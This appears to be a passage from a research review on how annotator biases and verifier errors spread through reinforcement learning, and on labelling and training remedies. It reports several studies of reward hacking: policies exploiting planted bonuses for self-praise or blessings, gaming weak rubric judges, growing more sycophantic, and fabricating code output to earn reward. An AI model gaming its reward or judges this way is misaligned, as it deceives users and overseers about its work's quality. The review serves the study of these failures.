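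Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that went along with the mistake had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

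The reward models favoured correction on most questions, yet a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version before reinforcement learning. A few flattering answers with very high scores could help explain the increase, as could larger shifts on the questions where the reward favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked with finished reward models, so they couldn't change the annotators to test whether they caused the bias. Their questions also had correct answers, unlike most questions about values.

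Annotators' tastes also show in models' vocabulary. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models trained on human feedback use considerably more than models without that training. In an experiment, participants then preferred texts containing more of these words. If newly recruited readers share the taste, it isn't peculiar to the people who labelled the original data. Training may instead have amplified a mild preference that many readers share, making the words far more common than they are in human writing. The paper doesn't establish whether the taste comes from who the evaluators are or from the task of comparing texts.

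An earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had a less clear result. In one set of comparisons involving the word "delve", participants preferred the scientific abstracts without the overused words. The paper suggests that some of them may have come to associate "delve" with AI. If so, testing readers years after the labelling may not reveal the original annotators' tastes.

### Planting a quirk in the judge

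Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the quirk themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. A larger model scored each answer against a written list of criteria (a rubric). The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature (a particular set of words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a certain format). They also kept the score without the bonus to check whether the answers themselves were improving.

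In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478 of training. In five of these six, use of the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The policy never exploited blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the format in the medical ones. Wang and colleagues think these features were so rare in those tasks that the policy seldom earned the bonus.

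The policy exploited a quirk sooner if the favoured feature tended to occur in answers that were already good for other reasons. In the instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were at first slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478. The policy would probably exploit an annotator's fondness for a warm tone early, because answers that are good for other reasons often have a warm tone.

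Rewarding quirks lowered the model's performance. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Some quirks did less harm. On the medical test, the model rewarded for blessings scored 43.2, slightly above its starting score of 42.8 but below the 47.4 it reached when trained without a bonus.

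These planted quirks were large, because an answer needed only a score above 0.5 to count as successful. A verifier that learned from many annotators would probably have weaker quirks.

The effect can also depend on what usually accompanies the rewarded feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the accuracies in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. A model trained with a correct checker solved 85.6% of the problems. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

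When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model added it at the start and mostly kept reasoning correctly. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the output, so rewarding one word changed its whole way of answering. Similarly, if annotators liked the words "your choice", a policy might learn to give the vague, hands-off advice that often surrounds them. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, the policy did not exploit a trigger that earned the false reward only half the time, so a policy may be less likely to pick up a quirk that only some annotators share.

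### Exploiting a written rubric

In the classic experiment on exploiting a reward model, from 2022, Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned reward model while tracking a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the real goal. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold score, as *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises.

Newer experiments have tested whether written criteria prevent this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, for some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for others. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results.

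Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The share could rise because the policy finds more of the verifier's mistakes, or because it runs out of real improvements to make. A separate medical test suggests that answers did get worse. The policy trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

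The mistakes were of three types, all about equally common. The verifiers accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the required claim. Both verifiers made these types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes overall. People make similar inferences. In a study by Van der Velden and colleagues, for example, participants usually inferred a position from sentences that didn't state one. A value verifier could learn this habit from its annotators, and a policy could then earn credit by hinting at a value without acting on it.

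Even the strong verifier did not guarantee better answers. Gupta and Joshi found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains in completeness coincided with declines in factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found a similar trade-off between the parts of a rubric. Total scores rose while scores on some parts fell, because the policy favoured whatever the rubric covered most heavily. If a rubric for autonomy had five criteria about listing options and one about leaving the decision to the user, a policy could raise its total score by listing more options, even if it also pressed the user harder to choose one.

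### Why studies of random error disagree

Some researchers report that reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of error in the reward, and others report that such error is destructive. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) contradict each other most directly. The table compares results for models from the Qwen family on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Gupta and Joshi report the figures for *Spurious Rewards* and for Lv and colleagues (2025).

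| Study | What was wrong with the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Each answer got a random reward | Accuracy rose 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards |
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards were reversed on 40% of questions | Accuracy reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards |
| Zhu and Kang | Every answer key was wrong, taken from a model's own mistakes | Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys |
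| Zhu and Kang | Every answer key was a random number | Accuracy fell below that of the untrained model |

These studies tested different kinds of error. When 40% of rewards are reversed at random, a right answer still earns a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one only 40%. At 50%, right and wrong answers earn rewards equally often, and Lv and colleagues' model stopped learning.

A wrong answer key, by contrast, rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys came from the kind of model they were training, so the policy was already inclined to give those answers. With the wrong keys, it earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct ones. The same could happen with values if annotators share a misreading that the policy is also prone to, such as treating any polite answer as respectful of autonomy.

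The papers also use different baselines. *Spurious Rewards* emphasises the gain over an untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the loss compared with training on correct labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, the model trained with random rewards scored 7.7 points lower than the one trained with correct rewards, close to the 9.0 points that Zhu and Kang report for wrong keys.

Part of the dispute was about mislabelled data. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had trained on "wrong" answers and reported accuracy within 5% of that from training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang rechecked the "wrong" answers and found that 16.4% were right. When they removed those, the gap grew to 9 points.

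The gains from random rewards need another explanation, because a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct. The gains were largest for Qwen2.5-Math, while models from other families improved little or got worse. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, which suggests it had seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this kind of training brings out memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards barely helped early versions of a model but sometimes worked well on versions from the middle of its training. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved.

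Models can tolerate only limited random error, too. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, even though right answers still earned more reward on average than wrong ones. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the training set-up.

Zhu and Kang also tested human errors, using 600 examples in which annotators had translated questions into database queries. They found that 372 needed correcting. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Human labelling errors can therefore do substantial harm, although value labels can't be checked the way database queries can.

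But natural errors don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a set of programming tests that accepted some incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. They also report that the false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps.

### How close these experiments come to a value verifier

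The table shows what each of the main training experiments tested.

| Study | What the labels or rewards covered | Where the quirk or error came from | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Toxicity and emotional awareness | Real groups of raters | DPO |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stance on social and political topics | Artificial labels that always favoured one side | PPO, DPO, SimPO |
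| Shapira and colleagues | Preferences, tested on factual questions | Existing reward models | Choosing the best of several answers; PPO |
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction following and medical advice | A planted bonus | GRPO |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical and scientific answers | Mistakes by a model verifier | GRPO |
| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | Planted mistakes | A variant of GRPO |
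| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics and database queries | Wrong answer keys, some written by people | GRPO |

Only Ali and colleagues changed the annotators, and only Bhatia and colleagues measured positions on contested questions. The experiments with the clearest evidence that quirks spread used model judges or automatic checkers, so those quirks did not come from annotators' labels.

Together, these findings make it likely that reinforcement learning would spread a quirk in a value verifier if the verifier rewarded the quirk consistently, the policy produced it occasionally before training, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model were low enough. Ren and colleagues' work on the Twitter annotators suggests that a model can learn individual labelling habits, but nobody has measured how large a bonus a verifier would give such a habit after learning from a few people's value labels.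 Wang and colleagues set the bonus themselves, at 0.5 in their main runs.

Exploitation would also be harder to notice in a policy trained to respect autonomy. Egashira and colleagues could calculate the right answer to every sum, and Wang and colleagues had a second score that left out the bonus, so they could see performance fall as the reward rose. A developer training for autonomy has no such check, and the original annotators would probably approve of answers that matched their own habits.

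## Which changes to labelling and training reduce the problem?

A developer can change who labels the data, what question they answer, how the verifier learns from their labels, and how hard training pushes the policy towards a high score. Each change helps with only some kinds of disagreement. For example, adding annotators helps average out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

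### More labels for random error

Suppose $n$ annotators, drawn at random from the population, each label a text $m$ times. With the same symbols as before for an annotator's general leaning ($a$), reading of the particular text ($r$) and random error ($e$), the variance of their average around the shared reading is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_r^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

Adding labellers reduces the variance from both lasting differences between people and random error, while repeat labels from the same people reduce only the variance from random error. If each source has a variance of 0.5, six people labelling once leave a variance of 0.17 in the average label, while three people labelling twice leave 0.25. Repeat labels are therefore an inefficient way to improve accuracy, and a developer needs only a small repeated sample to estimate how much of the disagreement is error.

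Each further annotator also adds less than the one before. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model on the labels of 3 to 100 of these people and compared it with a model trained on majority labels. The table shows the share of the total improvement achieved with each number of annotators, and the gain per added annotator in percentage points.

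| Annotators per text | Matching the spread of labels | Gain per annotator | Telling which texts divide people | Gain per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | | 51% | |
| 5 | 85% | 2.0 | 62% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.2 | 74% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.3 | 89% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.1 | 98% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.04 |

Three annotators per text provide much of the benefit if the verifier only has to predict roughly how people will split. A verifier that must flag contested answers needs more, perhaps 20. A developer with only three labels per text would probably gain less than the table suggests, because Kohli always used all 100 annotators to decide which version of the model to keep.

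*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also found little benefit beyond 20 annotators when measuring how polarised they are. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found higher numbers for tests of whether one model beats another. When the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxicity. A rater's habits affect every item they label, so a thousand labels from a few people contain less information than they seem to.

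Better training of annotators could also reduce slips, but the evidence from value labelling isn't encouraging. Experts agree with each other only slightly more than non-experts do, and the ValuesML teams met for a year without visibly improving. Training can also raise agreement by teaching everyone the trainer's reading. Kappa would rise just as much if nobody else shared that reading, so a developer should compare the trained annotators' labels with untrained people's.

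### Narrower criteria for vague labels

When annotators understand a label differently, they need a clearer question, but even a very concrete criterion can be read in more than one way. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), annotators checked whether the body of a guide cane had "sections that are a white color". One annotator took the plural to mean at least two white sections, while the rubric's designer would have accepted a single section.

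Criteria that call for judgement produce more disagreement. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 28% of judgements about critical analysis, such as whether an answer assesses limitations well, and on 14% to 15% for criteria about listing things or depth of detail. This doesn't show that rewriting the harder criteria would help, since what they assess may be harder to judge however they are worded.

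A rubric can also fail to measure what its criteria were meant to capture. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. A model had written three versions of each piece, using prompts designed to produce different levels of quality. The lawyers scored the work against detailed rubrics and also compared versions in pairs. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for rankings built from the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores. For single judgements the gap was much smaller (67% against 54%). Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring. However, the intended order came from the prompts, so a rubric that rewarded real merits the prompts hadn't varied would do badly on this test.

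Another advantage of comparisons is that people don't have to use a scale in the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, some annotators gave an extreme score 10% of the time, while others did so up to 81% of the time. Their rankings were closer to the group's when they compared items than when they rated them.

Dividing a value into separate dimensions may only move the disagreement to how those dimensions are weighted. Suppose two annotators judge a pair of replies on three criteria for autonomy. They agree that the first reply lists the options and gives reasons but presses the user to choose one, while the second only leaves the decision to the user. If each criterion counts for one point, the first reply wins by two to one. If leaving the decision to the user counts for three, the second wins by three to two. The annotators can still disagree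 about which reply respects autonomy more, even though they agree on every criterion, and whoever sets the weights decides which reply scores higher.

This is still an improvement, because a developer can publish the weights and change them without collecting new labels. When Zhang's annotators labelled dimensions separately, much of the disagreement over stance may have shifted to the choice of weights, though that study left out some disagreements about whether a dimension applied at all.

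### Broader pools and the spread of labels

If most annotators share a habit, the developer has to recruit different people or give the existing ones different weights. Suppose conservatives make up 40% of users but only 10 of 100 annotators. Giving each conservative's labels a weight of 4 and everyone else's a weight of 2/3 restores the balance, but the weighted labels are less precise, containing about as much information as those of 50 equally weighted people. Weighting also can't supply views that nobody in the pool holds. With only two conservatives, as in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, it would mostly amplify those two people's idiosyncrasies. Recruiting by age, gender and race may not be enough either, because the study of public "canceling" found no significant link between such traits and annotators' moral foundations scores.

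A broader pool of labellers is of little use if the verifier is then trained only on the majority label. It can instead be trained on the share of people who chose each label, so if 62 of 100 people say an answer complies, the target is 0.62 instead of 1. Kohli tested whether this does more than make the model less confident in general. The control models were trained on majority labels softened by the same amount for every text, which requires no extra labelling.

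The softened labels didn't help the model recognise contested texts. The correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.45 to 0.49, much the same as with plain majority labels. Training on the real spread of people's labels raised it to 0.64, and the advantage remained when Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20. Accuracy in predicting the majority label hardly changed (77.8% against 76.9%), so a developer who measured only accuracy would see no reason to collect the extra labels.

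Reward models may be harder to improve by training on individual votes, since those trained this way on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 got no better at identifying pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on. Even if a reward model predicts the split accurately, the minority's preferred answer can still almost disappear, because reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for departing from the original model can lead the trained model to give the majority's answer nearly every time.

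### Modelling individual readers

A verifier can instead predict how each person would label a text. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind for toxic comments. Their model learned to predict each annotator's rating, from 0 to 4, based on the comment and the annotator's demographic groups and individual identity. The developer then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system picks annotators who fit that makeup, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries with the same makeup and takes the median of the 100 averages.

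On new comments, the predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.90 for a model that made one prediction for everybody and 0.81 for a model that used only people's groups, so most of the improvement came from modelling individual habits. The error for Black annotators fell especially far, from 1.12 to 0.65.

Sixteen content moderators composed their own juries, in which the share of non-White jurors was nearly three times that in the original data. Their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, most often on comments that divided annotators. The new decisions weren't necessarily better. The standard classifier also worked differently, so some of the reversals may have come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors.

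More recent results show that how well a system predicts a person's labels depends heavily on what it knows about that person. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict individual annotators' labels. On irony, with 506 annotators, the best entry was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label, and no other entry clearly beat that rule. On paraphrases, the best entry cut the average error from 36% of the scale to 8%. But only four people had labelled the paraphrases, and the leading entries could read their written explanations. Prompted models benefited much more from examples of a person's labels than from demographic information. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new users.

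Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave a small language model a person's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of ten texts, and asked which values that person saw in one of them. The average F1 over five people rose from 0.22 without these labels to 0.35 with them, and the best individual result was 0.44. This gain is modest, even though the prompt included the person's other labels for the text, which a verifier scoring a new answer wouldn't have. Epstein and colleagues' personalised model, which required each person to answer 25 questions, was also only slightly better than a version that made the same prediction for everyone.

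### Who decides whose reading counts?

Even if a model predicts how each person reads a text, somebody must still choose whose reading a public verifier should use when people disagree. A platform has to keep or remove a comment for everybody, and a developer who trains one policy for all users needs one score per answer.

Gordon and colleagues reply that majority voting already involves this choice implicitly. Their dataset amounted to a jury that was 74% White. A developer who chooses a jury deliberately at least has to think about who is on it, and can change its makeup without collecting new labels. Gordon and colleagues also want developers to publish the jury's makeup and let outsiders try other juries, so that people can object to the selection. The makeup can vary by subject, for instance by including more women when the jury judges misogynistic comments.

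*Jury Learning* concedes that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its own policy. The paper claims that the procedure is fair, but a fair procedure can still produce unfair outcomes. Choosing jurors by subject also raises the question of who decides which groups a comment affects. The system puts annotators' privacy at risk too, because it needs sensitive information about them that an attacker might recover.

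Developers can reduce the problem by personalising only what mainly concerns the user, such as how firmly to give advice, and keeping a common standard for harm to other people. They would still have to decide what counts as mainly the user's concern. The best practical argument for an explicit jury is that people can see the choice and contest it.

### Several reward models instead of one

The remaining remedies try to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's faults, rather than fix those faults. A developer can train several reward models, score each answer with all of them and combine the scores, for example by taking the lowest or the median. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer must first give the models a common one, or the lowest and median will be meaningless.

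Suppose four models give an answer a score of 2 and one gives it −3. The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Median | 2 |
| Mean | 1 |
| Mean minus a quarter of the variance | 0 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | −1 |
| Lowest score | −3 |

The cautious rules treat disagreement between the models as a warning that the score is unreliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the lowest score and a penalty for variance all follow from one formula:

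$$\tilde r = -\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The result approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. In the example, a $\beta$ of 2 gives −0.35.

A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes one that predicts the mean and spread of each answer's reward, compares them with those of recent answers and subtracts a multiple of the resulting uncertainty from the reward. This steers the policy towards familiar kinds of answer. All these cautious methods may give a good but unusual answer a low score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that always taking the lowest score can hurt performance.

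Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. They chose the summary with the highest average score from 64 candidates, and it beat the untuned model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when they used a typical single reward model. The five models in this ensemble were each pretrained separately, which is expensive. An ensemble whose models shared their pretraining and differed only in later training reached 87.3%.

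All five reward models in the ensemble had learned from the same preference labels, and they shared many quirks. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Annotators had slightly preferred summaries that copied from the original post, and after training the policy copied far more heavily. The ensemble couldn't prevent these shifts because all its members rewarded them.

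Penalties for disagreement also miss errors that all the reward models share. If every model adds 0.3 points for a formal tone, the average includes those 0.3 points, and there is no disagreement to penalise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal such an error. The scores would be identical if formal answers really were better, so a developer needs evidence other than the scores, such as labels from new people.

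They also calculate how much an ensemble can help. The variance of the average error is $v=\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one model's errors and $n_{\text{eff}}$, from the earlier formula, is the number of independent judges the ensemble is worth. When the policy keeps the best of $K$ answers, the score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, provided that very large errors are rare and the models aren't biased on that prompt. For a thousand answers and $\sigma=1$, the limit is 3.7 points with one model and 2.9 with five models whose errors correlate at 0.5. Adding more models at the same correlation can't bring it below 2.6. Training each model on different annotators could lower the correlation, but only where it comes from habits that those annotators don't share.

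### Holding the policy back

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting model, which limits amplification of every kind, including that of quirks nobody has noticed. But it limits improvements just as much. In the formality example, doubling the penalty weight halves both the unwanted rise in formality and the gain in true value.

A more selective remedy is to withhold reward where judges disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had two language models rate eight answers to each prompt against a rubric. If the two ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced its reward with the average for the other answers. This made the answer count as neither good nor bad, so the policy learned nothing from it.

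On HealthBench, training on the average of the two judges' scores gave a score of 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from training with the better judge alone. Withholding reward on the most disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347. A fuller version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was one of the judges in that version and also did the final scoring, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

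For values, the method would probably have to discard much more, because people disagreed on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, rather than 5%. Wherever the developer withheld reward, the policy would tend to keep its original behaviour, which may be no fairer than the majority's preference. The method would also miss any bias that both judges share, because it wouldn't make them disagree.

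If the developer already knows about a quirk, penalising it directly can work well and take little effort. When Liu and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, answers grew to an average of 3,869 characters. Adding a length penalty reduced the average to 1,815 characters, and the answers scored slightly higher.

### What to report about a value verifier

Other people can judge these remedies only if developers describe their labels in enough detail. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of research papers from 2018 to 2025, looks for the number of annotators per item and in total, how many items each person labelled, and which agreement measure the researchers used. A value verifier needs somewhat more:

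| What to report | Details that matter |
|---|---|
| Annotators | How many there were in total and per text, how many texts each one labelled, how the developer chose and trained them, and how their politics and values compare with those of the intended users |
| Agreement for each value | Raw agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient with its interval, and how many texts at least one annotator marked, all before any filtering or discussion |
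| Repeat-label agreement | How often the same people gave the same label after a delay, such as two weeks |
| Accuracy on clear and contested texts | Separate scores for each, with the rule used to tell them apart, and a test against people who labelled none of the training data |

Repeat labels needn't cost much, because a small sample can show roughly how consistent people are. If people give the same answer as before on 75% of 200 texts, the margin of error is about six percentage points, or somewhat more if a few people supply all the labels.

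Separate scores matter because an average can hide a verifier's failures on the texts where people disagree. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o's agreement with human raters was 0.79 where the raters fully agreed with each other, 0.56 where they partly disagreed and 0.22 where they fully disagreed.
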